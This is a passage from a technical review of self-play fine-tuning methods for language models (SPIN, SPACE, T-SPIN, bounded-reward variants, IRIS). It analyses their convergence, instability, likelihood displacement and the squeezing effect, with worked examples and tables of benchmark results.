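The quantity $\max_r J(\bar\pi,r)$ is the largest lead that any allowed reward can give the demonstrations over the averaged model's responses. The other part of the gap is the most that any model could outscore the demonstrations under the averaged reward. If the gap is zero, no allowed reward can separate the averaged model from the data.

The theorem bounds the gap by a constant times

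$$\frac{(D+B)\,R_{\max}^2}{\sqrt K}$$

Here all rewards are assumed to lie between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$, $D$ is the largest KL divergence from the data to any allowed model, and $B$ measures how far apart the allowed rewards can be. Halving the bound takes four times as many rounds. The proof also assumes that the allowed models include the data distribution and that the allowed rewards include the correct one. It uses the linear loss and sets $\lambda=\sqrt K/D$, so the penalty has to be stronger when more rounds are planned.

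Chen and colleagues' SPIN experiments do not meet these conditions, because they used the logistic loss and chose $\lambda$ without reference to $D$ or $K$. The reward is also unbounded, so Li and colleagues propose a squared-loss variant that keeps the ideal reward bounded. Even when the assumptions hold, a bound that shrinks as $1/\sqrt K$ guarantees little after the three or four rounds typical in practice.

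The guarantee also applies only to the average of the models, which can be close to the data even when the individual models do not converge. With $\lambda=1/2$, exact SPIN alternates between giving A a probability of 0.5 and 0.692. A model that picks one of these two at random produces A with probability 0.596, close to the correct 0.6. With rewards between −1 and 1, the expected reward of the demonstrations can exceed that of the first model by up to 0.2 and that of the second by up to 0.185, but that of their average by less than 0.01. Practitioners normally keep only the last model. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem gives no guarantee for it, and expect that one would need stronger assumptions about the game or the optimisation.

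Benchmark scores can't show whether the last model has converged to the data. Li and colleagues ran their variant for six iterations on Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, and its average score on four tests stopped improving after iteration 3. They see this as consistent with imitation, which cannot improve a model indefinitely. But scores can also level off because the pairs have lost their weight, because the model cannot represent the demonstrations, or because the tests don't measure the remaining differences. A more direct check would be to train a new classifier to distinguish the model's responses from demonstrations on prompts that neither had seen in training. If the classifier did much better than chance, the model would not have reached the data distribution.

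## Why does self-play fine-tuning become unstable, and do the repairs work?

### The evidence of instability

Chen and colleagues' scores rose in all four iterations of SPIN, but later experiments were less steady. *SPACE* reports five iterations from the Mistral-7B base model with 50,000 UltraChat demonstrations. The average over ten tests rose from 48.42 to 49.33 in iteration 2 (counting from 0), then fell back to 48.57. The GSM8K mathematics score moved much more. *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, by an overlapping group, describes another SPIN run from the same base model with the same amount of UltraChat data:

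| SPIN from Mistral-7B | Start | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SPACE*, average | 48.42 | 48.51 | 47.82 | 49.33 | 48.61 | 48.57 |
| *SPACE*, GSM8K | 37.68 | 38.29 | 32.85 | 40.26 | 34.87 | 34.70 |
| *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, GSM8K | 37.68 | 39.59 | 39.67 | 39.52 | 37.34 | 37.15 |

In iteration 1 the two GSM8K scores differ by nearly 7 points. The test has roughly 1,000 problems, so a score near 37% has a standard error of about 1.5 points, and chance in the test alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The runs' settings or their random samples of demonstrations may have produced different models. The second run's average, over a slightly different set of tests, was highest in iteration 0 instead of iteration 2. A decline at one iteration of a single run is therefore weak evidence about the method.

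Li and colleagues found that SPIN's mean score on four tests, averaged over five random seeds, rose in every iteration for Qwen3-4B and Mistral-7B. For Qwen3-14B, it fell by only 0.09 points in the last iteration. But they ran only three iterations, and the lasting decline reported in *SPACE* began after the third.

A second symptom appears within a single iteration. *SPACE* tracked the log-ratio reward of the demonstrations in iteration 0 and found that it fell under SPIN, which means the demonstrations were becoming less probable than they had been under the opponent. The reward of the sampled responses fell faster, so the demonstrations' margin over them still grew.

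### Does the loss become constant at the match?

As the model improves, its samples come to resemble the demonstrations. If a sampled response is identical to the demonstration, the lead is zero for any new model, and the loss for that pair is always $\log 2$. Every setting of the parameters then minimises the loss. Both papers conclude from this that training becomes unstable.

This is true of a pair of identical texts, but a model that matches the data only has the same distribution of texts, so the two texts in a pair can still differ. In the earlier two-response example, if the opponent matches the data, 52% of pairs contain the same response twice and have a constant loss. The other 48% pair A with B. The symmetry argument behind Theorem 5.2 applies to these pairs, so the opponent's distribution is still the only minimiser of the logistic loss.

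How firmly the loss holds the model there depends on $\lambda$. Suppose the new model raises the probability of A from 0.6 to 0.8:

| Loss | Increase in the average loss |
|---|---|
| Linear, any $\lambda$ | 0 |
| Logistic, $\lambda=0.1$ | 0.0006 |
| Logistic, $\lambda=1$ | 0.0555 |

The vanishing-gap argument therefore holds for the linear loss. *SPACE* extends it to SPIN in general, but misstates SPIN's loss as $\ell$ of the demonstration's reward minus $\ell$ of the sample's reward. That expression does average to zero for every model once the two distributions agree. But SPIN applies $\ell$ to the difference between the rewards, as *Triplets Better Than Pairs* correctly states.

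A constant loss would not damage the model by itself, because its gradient is zero. Sampling noise could, because the updates from individual pairs cancel only on average. The parameters therefore drift, and the linear loss does not correct the drift.

The logistic loss does pull them back, but only weakly when $\lambda$ is small. Near the match, the pull is proportional to $\lambda^2$ and the noise in each update is proportional to $\lambda$. RMSProp rescales the updates so that the noise is about the same size for any $\lambda$, which leaves a pull proportional to $\lambda$. If training stays near the match for long enough, the variance of the wandering is therefore about ten times as large at $\lambda=0.1$ as at $\lambda=1$.

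Even this weaker argument applies only when the model's samples closely match the demonstrations, and the experiments provide little evidence that the models reached that point. The demonstrations' reward was already falling in iteration 0, when the negatives came from the untuned Mistral-7B model and presumably differed most from ChatGPT's demonstrations.

### Other possible causes

A more likely source of trouble is that a pair loses almost all its weight in the gradient once the demonstration is well ahead of the model's own response. The weight is 0.007 when the demonstration leads by 5 and 0.993 when it trails by 5, about 150 times as large. Late in an iteration, training therefore concentrates on the pairs that the model still orders wrongly. Li and colleagues point out that a demonstration can be no better than the model's own response, or partly worse. Such pairs may well stay in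 the wrong order longest, in which case the model overfits the least reliable comparisons.

Overshooting at small $\lambda$ could also make scores alternate between iterations. The GSM8K scores in *SPACE* fall, rise and fall again, which fits this explanation, but the other run shows no such pattern. Neither set of scores is enough to identify a single cause. The success of any of the following repairs would not be enough either, because each one changes several things at once.

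### SPACE: a separate classification for each response

SPACE applies noise-contrastive estimation to self-play, with the opponent as the noise distribution. Instead of comparing two responses, it classifies each one separately as a demonstration or a sample. With $\mu$ samples per demonstration and $r(y)=\log\bigl(p_\theta(y|x)/p_t(y|x)\bigr)$, the loss is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\text{data}}}\left[\log\frac{1}{1+\mu e^{-r(y)}}\right]-\mu\,\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim p_t}\left[\log\frac{1}{1+\mu^{-1}e^{r(y')}}\right]$$

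The experiments mostly use $\mu=1$. The procedure is then Goodfellow's self-contrastive estimation with a copy that stays frozen for a whole iteration.

SPACE's loss constrains the value of each reward as well as the difference between them. Suppose the log-ratios of a demonstration and a sample are +2 and −2 in one model, and −2 and −6 in another. The difference is 4 in both cases, so SPIN's loss is the same, 0.018 at $\lambda=1$. SPACE's loss is 0.25 for the first model and 2.13 for the second, because the second has made the demonstration less probable.

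To find the fixed point, write the loss for one prompt as a sum over responses and differentiate it with respect to $p_\theta(y)$. Leaving out the prompt, the derivative is

$$-\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y)}{p_\theta(y)}+\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y)+\mu p_t(y)}{p_\theta(y)+\mu p_t(y)}=-\frac{\mu p_t(y)}{p_\theta(y)+\mu p_t(y)}\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y)}{p_\theta(y)}-1\right)$$

Multiplying by $\nabla_\theta p_\theta(y)=p_\theta(y)\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y)$ and summing gives

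$$\nabla_\theta L=-\sum_y\frac{\mu p_t(y)}{p_\theta(y)+\mu p_t(y)}\,\bigl(p_{\text{data}}(y)-p_\theta(y)\bigr)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y)$$

The difference in brackets contains the model in training, $p_\theta$. Theorem 1 in *SPACE* has the opponent, $p_t$, instead, although the paper's proof ends with $p_\theta$. The two versions agree at the start of an iteration, when the models are identical. Later they differ, and the formula in Theorem 1 would keep changing a model that already matched the data distribution, unless the opponent matched it too.

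With the correct gradient, each exact iteration takes the model to the data distribution if the model can represent that distribution and the opponent gives every response some probability. *SPACE* proves this. It also proves that a model at the data distribution stays there, and presents this as an advantage over SPIN. But Chen and colleagues had already proved that a model trained with SPIN stays there too, and SPIN with $\lambda=1$ also reaches the data distribution in one exact iteration.

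For small changes away from the match, SPACE's loss also rises by the same amount as SPIN's at $\lambda=1$. For a larger change, raising A from 0.6 to 0.8, SPACE's loss rises by 0.059 and SPIN's by 0.056. Near the match, SPACE's advantage over SPIN at $\lambda=0.1$ therefore comes from the different scale of the reward. Comparing SPACE with SPIN at $\lambda=1$ would show how much the separate classification adds.

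When SPACE started from the Mistral-7B base model, its average score rose in every iteration, from 50.18 to 52.43, and the reward of the demonstrations increased instead of falling. About three quarters of the 4-point gain over the base model came from GSM8K, TruthfulQA and IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions such as a minimum length.

More samples per demonstration helped only at first. With one, three and seven samples, the average was 50.18, 51.25 and 51.06 in iteration 0, but 51.83, 51.83 and 51.75 in iteration 2. Noise from too few negatives therefore doesn't seem to limit SPACE in later iterations.

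### T-SPIN: a third response and no reference model

T-SPIN, the method in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, adds a third response, $y_0$, which the initial model generates before training starts. It also removes the opponent's probability from the reward:

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\ell\bigl(\alpha\log p_\theta(y|x)-\alpha\log p_\theta(y'|x)\bigr)+\beta\,\ell\bigl(\alpha\log p_\theta(y'|x)-\alpha\log p_\theta(y_0|x)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

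The default settings are $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, with $\beta=0$ in iteration 0, when $y'$ and $y_0$ come from the same model. The extra term trains the model to prefer its recent responses to its original ones. This preference still provides a training signal if the recent responses match the demonstrations.

The paper drops the reference model because a higher log-ratio reward need not mean a higher probability. In iteration 1 of SPIN, the demonstration had the higher reward but the lower probability in nearly half the pairs. This need not be a fault. If the model matched the data, the demonstration and the model's sample would be draws from the same distribution, so when their probabilities differed, the demonstration would be less probable half the time. A model that always makes demonstrations more probable than its samples has therefore not matched the data.

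Removing the reference model also moves the fixed point. With $\alpha=1$ and no third response, the exact result of an iteration is

$$p_{t+1}(y|x)\;\propto\;\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y|x)}{p_t(y|x)}$$

If the opponent matches the data, this ratio is 1 for every response, so the next model gives all responses equal probability. In the two-response example, A's probability falls from the correct 0.6 to 0.5. The following iteration returns it to 0.6, and the cycle repeats forever.

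The third response damps this cycle, but the iterations settle on the wrong distribution. If the initial model gives A and B equal probability, the probability of A after each of the first five exact iterations with the default settings is 0.600, 0.509, 0.583, 0.523 and 0.572. It settles at 0.551, where the odds of A against B are the square root of the odds in the data.

The paper proves the form of the opponent's best response and of the gradient, but it has no theorem about fixed points or convergence. In practice, training stops well before the loss reaches its minimum, so having the wrong fixed point need not lower benchmark scores. The loss gives the most weight to pairs in which the demonstration is currently less probable than the sample.

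The paper's main test starts from the fine-tuned Zephyr model that Chen and colleagues used:

| Average of ten tests | Start | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 38.56 | 40.07 | 39.84 | 41.14 | 40.92 | 40.62 |
| T-SPIN without third response | 38.56 | 39.75 | 39.45 | 41.63 | 41.64 | 41.79 |
| T-SPIN | 38.56 | 39.75 | 42.56 | 42.79 | 43.23 | 43.47 |

The third response accounted for 1.7 points of the final score. Without it, the average dipped once and then rose slowly, so the reference-free loss did not produce the endless alternation that occurs with exact iterations.

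More than half of T-SPIN's gain comes from IFEval, where the score rose from 2.76 to 31.08. Mistral-7B, the base model from which Zephyr was fine-tuned, scores 23.63 on the same test. This again suggests that Zephyr has trouble with the prompt format, and T-SPIN may mostly have fixed that. When training started from the Mistral-7B base model instead, T-SPIN's average score still rose in every iteration and ended at 45.02, compared with 42.32 for SPIN.

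### A bounded reward

Li and colleagues instead limit the size of the reward. In SPIN the ideal reward is the logarithm of $p_{\text{data}}/p_t$, which goes to minus infinity for a response that the demonstrator never gives. They subtract a penalty on squared rewards, so the ideal reward at each response maximises

$$p_{\text{data}}\Bigl(r-\frac c2r^2\Bigr)-p_t\Bigl(r+\frac c2r^2\Bigr)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

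$$r=\frac1c\cdot\frac{p_{\text{data}}-p_t}{p_{\text{data}}+p_t}$$

which always lies between $-1/c$ and $1/c$. With this reward, the game measures the mismatch by a form of the $\chi^2$ divergence, which compares squared differences between probabilities, instead of the KL divergence.

The method uses a squared loss to pull the log-ratio reward of each demonstration towards $1/c$ and that of each sample towards $-1/c$. Another penalty discourages the model from moving far from the opponent. For a single pair, the loss has a minimum at finite rewards, whereas SPIN's loss can always fall further. In the experiments, the size of the gradient stayed between about 10 and 100 instead of collapsing as it did under SPIN.

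The data distribution is a fixed point of this method. If the opponent matches the data, every response is equally likely to appear with the target $1/c$ and with $-1/c$, so the best-fitting reward is zero. The method can still overshoot, even though the reward is bounded. When the opponent is close to the data distribution and there is no penalty on changes, an exact iteration multiplies the error in log-odds by $1-1/(2c\lambda)$, so the method converges only if $c\lambda$ is above 1/4. With $c\lambda=1$, one iteration moves A from 0.50 to about 0.55, halfway to its correct probability.

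Li and colleagues argue that bounded rewards also tighten their convergence bound. But their duality gap is a difference in reward, so shrinking all the rewards shrinks the gap even if the models don't change.

The following are averages of the four tests that they report, ARC, MMLU, HellaSwag and Winogrande, after three iterations:

| Model | Start | SPIN | SPACE | Bounded reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
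| Qwen3-4B | 63.24 | 64.78 | 65.70 | 66.67 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.16 | 64.47 | 64.81 | 65.53 |
| Qwen3-14B | 72.91 | 73.35 | 73.62 | 74.02 |

In another experiment, limiting the lead was not enough to improve the model much. *SPACE* tests a self-play version of IPO, a preference-training method that uses a squared loss to pull the lead towards a fixed target. The model's average score stayed between 48.13 and 48.54 over five iterations, close to the base model's 48.42. The results may differ because IPO's loss depends only on the difference between the rewards, while Li and colleagues give each reward its own target.

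### IRIS: an adjustable divergence

Liao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *IRIS*, argue that no single measure of mismatch suits every stage of training. Their method uses the Rényi divergence, a family of measures with an adjustable order $\alpha$. The family includes the KL divergence as $\alpha$ approaches 1 and a function of the $\chi^2$ divergence at $\alpha=2$. With $r$ again standing for the log-ratio without $\lambda$, the loss is

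$$-\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\text{data}}}\bigl[e^{(\alpha-1)r(y)}\bigr]+\frac1\alpha\log\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim p_t}\bigl[e^{\alpha r(y')}\bigr]$$

Liao and colleagues prove that the data distribution minimises this loss for every positive $\alpha$ other than 1. So, as with SPACE, an iteration that minimised the loss exactly would reach the data distribution from any opponent that gives every response some probability, and further exact iterations would stay there.

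The practical version depends on how the averages are taken. With one demonstration and one sample per prompt, averaging within each prompt would make the logarithms cancel the exponentials, leaving only the linear loss $r(y')-r(y)$ whatever the value of $\alpha$. Liao and colleagues avoid this by normalising the weights over a batch of different prompts, which keeps the same minimum. But because the weights are exponential, a few responses can dominate a batch. At $\alpha=2$, a sample whose log-ratio is 3 higher than another's counts about 400 times as much.

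The loss also does not fix the overall level of the rewards, because adding the same amount to every log-ratio lowers the first term and raises the second equally. Liao and colleagues found that the demonstrations' reward rose during training, which they attribute to treating demonstrations and samples separately. But as in SPIN, the loss would be the same if all the rewards fell by the same amount.

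Their schedule sets $\alpha$ to 1 plus half the gap between the average rewards of demonstrations and samples, and keeps it between 0.5 and 3. They define this gap at the start of an iteration, when the new model is identical to the opponent, so every log-ratio is zero and $\alpha$ would be 1. The reported $\alpha$ starts near 3 in iteration 0 and falls towards 2, so the implementation must measure the gap differently.

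Adjusting $\alpha$ improved the results. Starting from the Zephyr model, the adaptive schedule reached an average score of 44.57 in iteration 4, and a preset schedule that lowered $\alpha$ step by step reached 43.92. With $\alpha$ fixed at 2, the average peaked at 42.86 in iteration 2 and then fell to 42.18. All three versions have the data distribution as their exact fixed point, so having the correct fixed point did not prevent the decline when $\alpha$ stayed at 2.

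### Mixing past opponents

*SPACE* (Alami and colleagues, 2024) changes the source of the negatives by sampling them from a geometric mixture of past models, which averages the models' log-probabilities and normalises the result. If one past model overshot in one direction and the next in the other, their errors partly cancel in the mixture.

In the recursion from the previous section, exact iterations converge near the match for any $\lambda$ above 1/2. If 3/4 of the negatives come from the current model and 1/4 from the one before, while the reward still uses the current model as its reference, this threshold falls to 1/4. Equal weights leave it at 1/2, and neither mixture makes $\lambda=0.1$ stable.

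The data distribution is a fixed point once every model in the mixture matches it. Until then, older models can push the current model away from the data distribution even if the current model already matches it, as the reused negatives could in Chen and colleagues' experiment.

### How well the comparisons support the repairs

Liao and colleagues compare four of the repairs with SPIN, using the Zephyr model, the same 50,000 demonstrations and ten tests:

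| Method | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 40.08 | 39.77 | 41.17 | 40.77 |
| SPACE | 41.10 | 41.48 | 41.88 | 42.21 |
| Bounded reward | 40.64 | 41.69 | 42.40 | 42.18 |
| T-SPIN | 39.90 | 42.51 | 42.90 | 43.36 |
| IRIS | 40.90 | 43.12 | 43.77 | 44.28 |

In iteration 4, SPACE, T-SPIN and IRIS improved again, while the bounded-reward method fell to 41.91. That method had improved steadily in Li and colleagues' own experiments, which ran for three iterations. In each of the four papers, the newly proposed method performs best, and only Li and colleagues say their main results cover several seeds.

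SPACE has the broadest support, since two other groups also found that it beat SPIN on average. The size of its advantage depends on the tests. In the original paper's results after three iterations from Mistral-7B, SPACE led by 2.5 points across all ten tests, but by 1.1 on the four that Li and colleagues also used. Li and colleagues' own experiments found a lead of between 0.3 and 0.9 points. The evidence that IRIS beats the other methods comes only from Liao and colleagues' experiments.

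Liao and colleagues' results for T-SPIN are surprisingly close to the published ones, so they may not be independent support for the method. In all five iterations, their average is within 0.15 points of the figure in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*. Their first four GSM8K scores for SPIN are also within 0.25 points of that paper's, a difference of two or three problems. The two earlier SPIN runs from Mistral-7B differed by up to 7 points on the same test. Shared code, data and random seeds could produce such close agreement, but the runs would then be weak evidence of how the methods behave when those change.

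## Where does the probability go when a language model's own outputs are pushed down?

During SPIN training, the demonstrations can lose probability along with the model's own samples. The probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt sum to one, so other responses must gain whatever these two lose. The SPIN loss depends only on how the demonstration's probability changes relative to the sampled response's, so it does not determine which other responses gain.

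Most research on this question concerns DPO, which has the same form of loss as SPIN but usually trains on pairs that a judge has ranked. These studies show what effects such a loss can have, but not how often the same effects occur in SPIN.

### One step on four responses

Suppose a model gives four possible responses to a prompt the probabilities 0.60, 0.29, 0.10 and 0.01. The model samples the first, and the third is the demonstration. Each response has a score, and the softmax function turns scores into probabilities by taking their exponentials and dividing by the sum. A gradient step of size $\eta$ that lowers the log-probability of response $j$ changes the scores $z_i$ by

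$$\Delta z_j=-\eta\,(1-p_j),\qquad \Delta z_i=+\eta\,p_i\quad\text{for } i\neq j$$

The scores of the other responses rise in proportion to their current probabilities. With a step size of 5, the runner-up's score rises by 1.45 and the demonstration's by only 0.5. The last two columns show two possible second steps, one that lowers the same response again and one that lowers the runner-up:

| Response | Start | Lower the sampled response | Lower it again | Lower the runner-up instead |
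|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled | 0.60 | 0.05 | below 0.001 | 0.11 |
| Runner-up | 0.29 | 0.83 | 0.996 | 0.56 |
| Demonstration | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.004 | 0.31 |
| Rare | 0.01 | 0.01 | below 0.001 | 0.01 |

The first step lowers the probability of the sampled response by 0.55, and almost all of that goes to the runner-up. When the second step pushes down the same response, that response has little probability left to lose, but the demonstration loses nearly all of its own.

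### Why raising the demonstration may not be enough

The table leaves out the other half of the SPIN update, which raises the demonstration's probability. If each response has its own score, raising the demonstration lowers the runner-up's score by exactly as much as lowering the sampled response raises it, so the side effects cancel. With a step size of 5 for both halves, the demonstration's probability rises from 0.10 to 0.98. It rises at any step size, so its fall in practice must have a cause that this example omits.

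One possible cause is that text consists of many tokens. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) points out that the two halves cancel only when they act in the same context. Once the demonstration and the sampled response differ, their later tokens follow different text. Training then lowers the probability of the sampled tokens in contexts that the demonstration never reaches, and the most likely alternative there gains probability, as the runner-up does in the table.

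Shared parameters are another possible cause. Suppose training can change only one number, $s$, inside the network. Raising $s$ by 1 raises the score of "Yes" by 1, lowers that of "No" by 1 and lowers that of "Never" by 2. The model starts with probabilities of 0.10, 0.85 and 0.05 for these answers, and the trainer wants to make "No" more likely relative to "Never". Raising $s$ achieves this, because the score of "Never" falls faster than that of "No". After $s$ rises by 1, "No" is 46 times as likely as "Never", up from 17 times. But the probability of "No" has fallen to 0.53, and that of "Yes" has risen to 0.46.

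### Likelihood displacement

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, observed this in real models. They call it likelihood displacement when the loss falls but the preferred responses become less probable on average. To rule out complicated causes, they trained on a single prompt with one-token answers. The prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. They first fine-tuned each model on the preferred answers and then used DPO on one randomly chosen prompt. These are the largest falls during training, averaged over ten prompts:

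| Model | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Probability of preferred answer | Notable gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.03 | yes, in other spellings |

The shift in the last row is harmless, because the probability went to the same word without a capital or with a space in front. In the other rows, some of the probability went to answers with a different or opposite meaning.

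Their theory traces the effect to the vectors that the network uses to represent text. For whole responses, they add up the network's internal vectors over all positions, giving $H^+$ for the preferred response and $H^-$ for the rejected one. Their similarity score is

$$\langle H^+,H^-\rangle-\|H^+\|^2$$

where the first term is the inner product of the two sums. A high score means that lowering the rejected response also tends to lower the preferred one. To test this, Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in a preference dataset by score and trained on groups of 512 from different parts of the ranking. The higher a group's score, the more its preferred responses fell, and in the lowest-scoring groups they rose. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict the fall.

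A second experiment is closer to SPIN, because the rejected responses came from the model itself. Razin and colleagues tried to make two chat models refuse unsafe requests more often. They sampled two responses to each request from the model being trained, and a judge preferred refusals. The models already refused most requests, so over 70% of the pairs contained two refusals, and a separate reward model chose between them. DPO on these pairs made the models less safe. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. They fell similarly on requests outside the training set.

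Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores prevented the fall. Adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss also prevented it, but refusal rates rose less than with the filtered pairs. Both responses in each pair came from the model in this experiment, whereas SPIN takes the preferred responses from the demonstrations. If the result carries over to SPIN, the risk should grow as the model's samples come to resemble the demonstrations. If their distributions matched exactly, however, the effects of different pairs would cancel on average.

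### The squeezing effect

The size of the effect also depends on how likely the rejected response was. If the step in the four-response example lowers the rare response instead, its score falls by 4.95 and the score of the most likely response rises by 3. The probability of the most likely response then rises from 0.60 to 0.90, even though the rare response started at only 0.01, and the demonstration drops from 0.10 to 0.01.

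For a softmax classifier with fixed features, Ren and Sutherland prove that lowering one answer's probability always raises that of the most likely other answer. The remaining answers may rise or fall. They tend to fall when the distribution is concentrated on a few answers, and when the lowered answer was already unlikely. Ren and Sutherland call this shift toward the most likely answer the squeezing effect.

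Ren and Sutherland then looked for the effect in language models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters, trained with DPO on 5,000 preference pairs. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the preferred and rejected responses, paraphrases of both and several unrelated texts. Nearly all of these became less probable. To find where the probability went, they recorded the probability of the most likely next token at every position in each preferred response. The total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs, while supervised fine-tuning raised the log-probability of the preferred responses from −130 to −90. The most likely tokens need not form a sensible response when put together, and they suggest that this concentration may explain why models sometimes repeat phrases after DPO.

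Ren and Sutherland also tested a remedy, which was to fine-tune the model on both the preferred and the rejected responses before DPO, so that the rejected ones were no longer unlikely. The probabilities of the tracked responses then fell more slowly. This model's win rate against the usual one was 47% at first. After four epochs of DPO, it was 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude.

SPIN starts each iteration in a similar position, because its rejected responses come from the model and are therefore fairly likely. But it then keeps lowering their probability until the next iteration. If training spreads the fall evenly over a long response, as in the earlier 200-token example, each token loses only a few per cent, too little to make any of them rare. If training concentrates the fall on a few tokens, they can become rare enough for squeezing to matter. Ren and Sutherland include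 SPIN in a diagram of their theory but did not track it in experiments. They left methods that generate new responses during training to future work, because such methods are hard to study with a fixed set of test responses.

Later work has extended the analysis to other kinds of training. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) points out that GRPO and machine unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a model, also lower the probability of selected outputs. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) studies models that take images and text, and attributes squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected responses that the model already ranks low. DPO gives such pairs less weight, but the paper argues that it often doesn't reduce the weight enough, because the gradient from the rejected response is large and noisy. In the softmax formula, the direct push on a response is proportional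 to $1-p_j$, so it is strongest for the least likely responses. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses Ren and Sutherland's method to study models that refuse harmless requests, but analyzes only the first token of each response.

### Responses outside the training pairs

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, give an extreme example. A reference model produces responses 1 and 2 with probability 0.5 each and never produces response 3. The only training pair prefers response 1 to response 2. If the new model gives these two probabilities $a$ and $b$, the DPO loss is

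$$\log\bigl(1+(b/a)^\beta\bigr)$$

where $\beta$ plays the role of SPIN's $\lambda$. The loss is zero whenever $b=0$ and $a$ is positive. A model with probabilities of 0.1, 0 and 0.9 therefore minimises it, although it mostly gives a response that neither the reference model nor the training data contains.

The loss permits this outcome, and a separate experiment by Xu and colleagues produced a milder version of it in training. They trained a small network on eight prompts with eight possible responses each, using pairs that covered only some of the responses. DPO raised the probability of one uncovered response from 0.11 to 0.23. PPO, a reinforcement-learning method, kept uncovered responses at low probability. It samples from the current model throughout training and penalises departures from the reference model on those samples, so the penalty also applies to responses outside the pairs.

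The damage was much greater on a set of difficult programming problems. Xu and colleagues trained a 34-billion-parameter model with DPO on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset. Before DPO, the fine-tuned model had solved 15.2% of the test problems. After one epoch of DPO, it solved none and often wrote meaningless code.

### What fresh samples correct

New samples can show where the probability has gone. After the first step in the four-response example, the runner-up has a probability of 0.83, so a new sample will probably be the runner-up. Lowering the runner-up's probability then raises the demonstration's from 0.11 to 0.31 (last column of the table). Lowering the original sample's probability again would have reduced the demonstration's to 0.004.

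The same softmax formula gives the average effect of many negatives. If they come from a distribution $q$ and the current model is $p_\theta$, they change the score of response $y$ on average by

$$\eta\,\bigl(p_\theta(y)-q(y)\bigr)$$

With old negatives, training further raises the probability of a response that has already become more likely than it was under $q$. This feedback disappears when the negatives come from the current model, because the two probabilities are then equal.

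In SPIN, raising the probability of the demonstrations offsets the feedback as long as both halves of the update have equal weight. On average, the score of $y$ then changes in proportion to $p_{\text{data}}(y)-q(y)$, so the score of a runner-up that never appears in the demonstrations should fall. But this average assumes many samples per prompt, and SPIN draws only one in each iteration. In 60% of cases that sample is the most likely response, and the runner-up is not pushed down until at least the next iteration.

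Fresh samples correct common errors much faster than rare ones. The rare response in the example has a 1% chance of appearing in one draw, so three or four iterations will probably miss it. Sharing parameters across prompts helps, because making a habit less likely on one prompt also makes it less likely on others. With 50,000 prompts, a habit that appears in one response out of 100 produces about 500 negatives per iteration, while one that appears in one response out of 100,000 produces a negative every second iteration on average.

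Errors may do little harm while they are rare. If one becomes common, the model will sample it, and training can then push it down. Energy-based models lack this safeguard because their samplers may never reach a low-energy region, however much probability it has.

A fresh negative also needs to be paired with a demonstration. Once the runner-up's probability has reached 0.996, pushing it down barely changes it, because the push is proportional to $1-p_j$. Raising the demonstration in the same step brings the demonstration's probability from 0.004 to 0.99. However, SPIN has no judge, so it also lowers good responses that have become common but aren't among the demonstrations.

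The best results for repeated sampling come from experiments that did use a judge. Xu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B to give safe answers. With DPO on existing pairs, 71.8% of its answers were safe. They then generated new responses from the same starting model, ranked them with a reward model and replaced the reference model after each round. The share of safe answers was 86.7% after one round and 99.7% after two. Both the judge and the responses differed between the two experiments, so fresh sampling may account for only part of the gain. The answers became less helpful than those of the model trained on existing pairs.

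On programming problems, repeated sampling did not stop DPO from making the model worse. In the experiment where DPO had reduced the success rate to zero, the repeated version reached 3.2%, compared with 15.2% for the fine-tuned model. On an easier set of problems, many of the pairs resembled SPIN's, because when the model failed to write a correct program, Xu and colleagues paired its incorrect attempt with a correct solution from the dataset. The repeated version still did worse than the fine-tuned model at all three sizes tested. With the largest model, the repeated version solved 34.2% of the introductory problems, compared with 38.6% after fine-tuning and 44.4% with PPO.

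Ren and Sutherland warn that repetition could make the problem worse. Squeezing shifts probability toward the outputs that are already most likely under the model, and each new round starts from a more concentrated distribution. Whether repetition helps or hurts presumably depends on how far training moves the model before it draws new samples.

### Choosing hard negatives by contrastive divergence

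Instead of drawing a negative at random, a trainer can look among several candidates for the ones that have gained probability. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence*, do this with a method they call MC-PO. They treat preference training as fitting an energy-based model,

$$p(y|x)\;\propto\;\mu(y|x)\,e^{\beta r(y)},\qquad r(y)=\log\frac{p_\theta(y|x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

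where $\mu$ is the distribution that supplies the candidates and $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model. The likelihood gradient then needs negatives from $p$, and the method obtains them with one step of a Markov chain, as CD-1 does:

1. Start at the preferred response.
2. Take several candidate responses from $\mu$.
3. Give each response, including the preferred one, a weight of $e^{\beta r}$ and pick one in proportion to its weight.
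4. Use the chosen response as the negative in the update.

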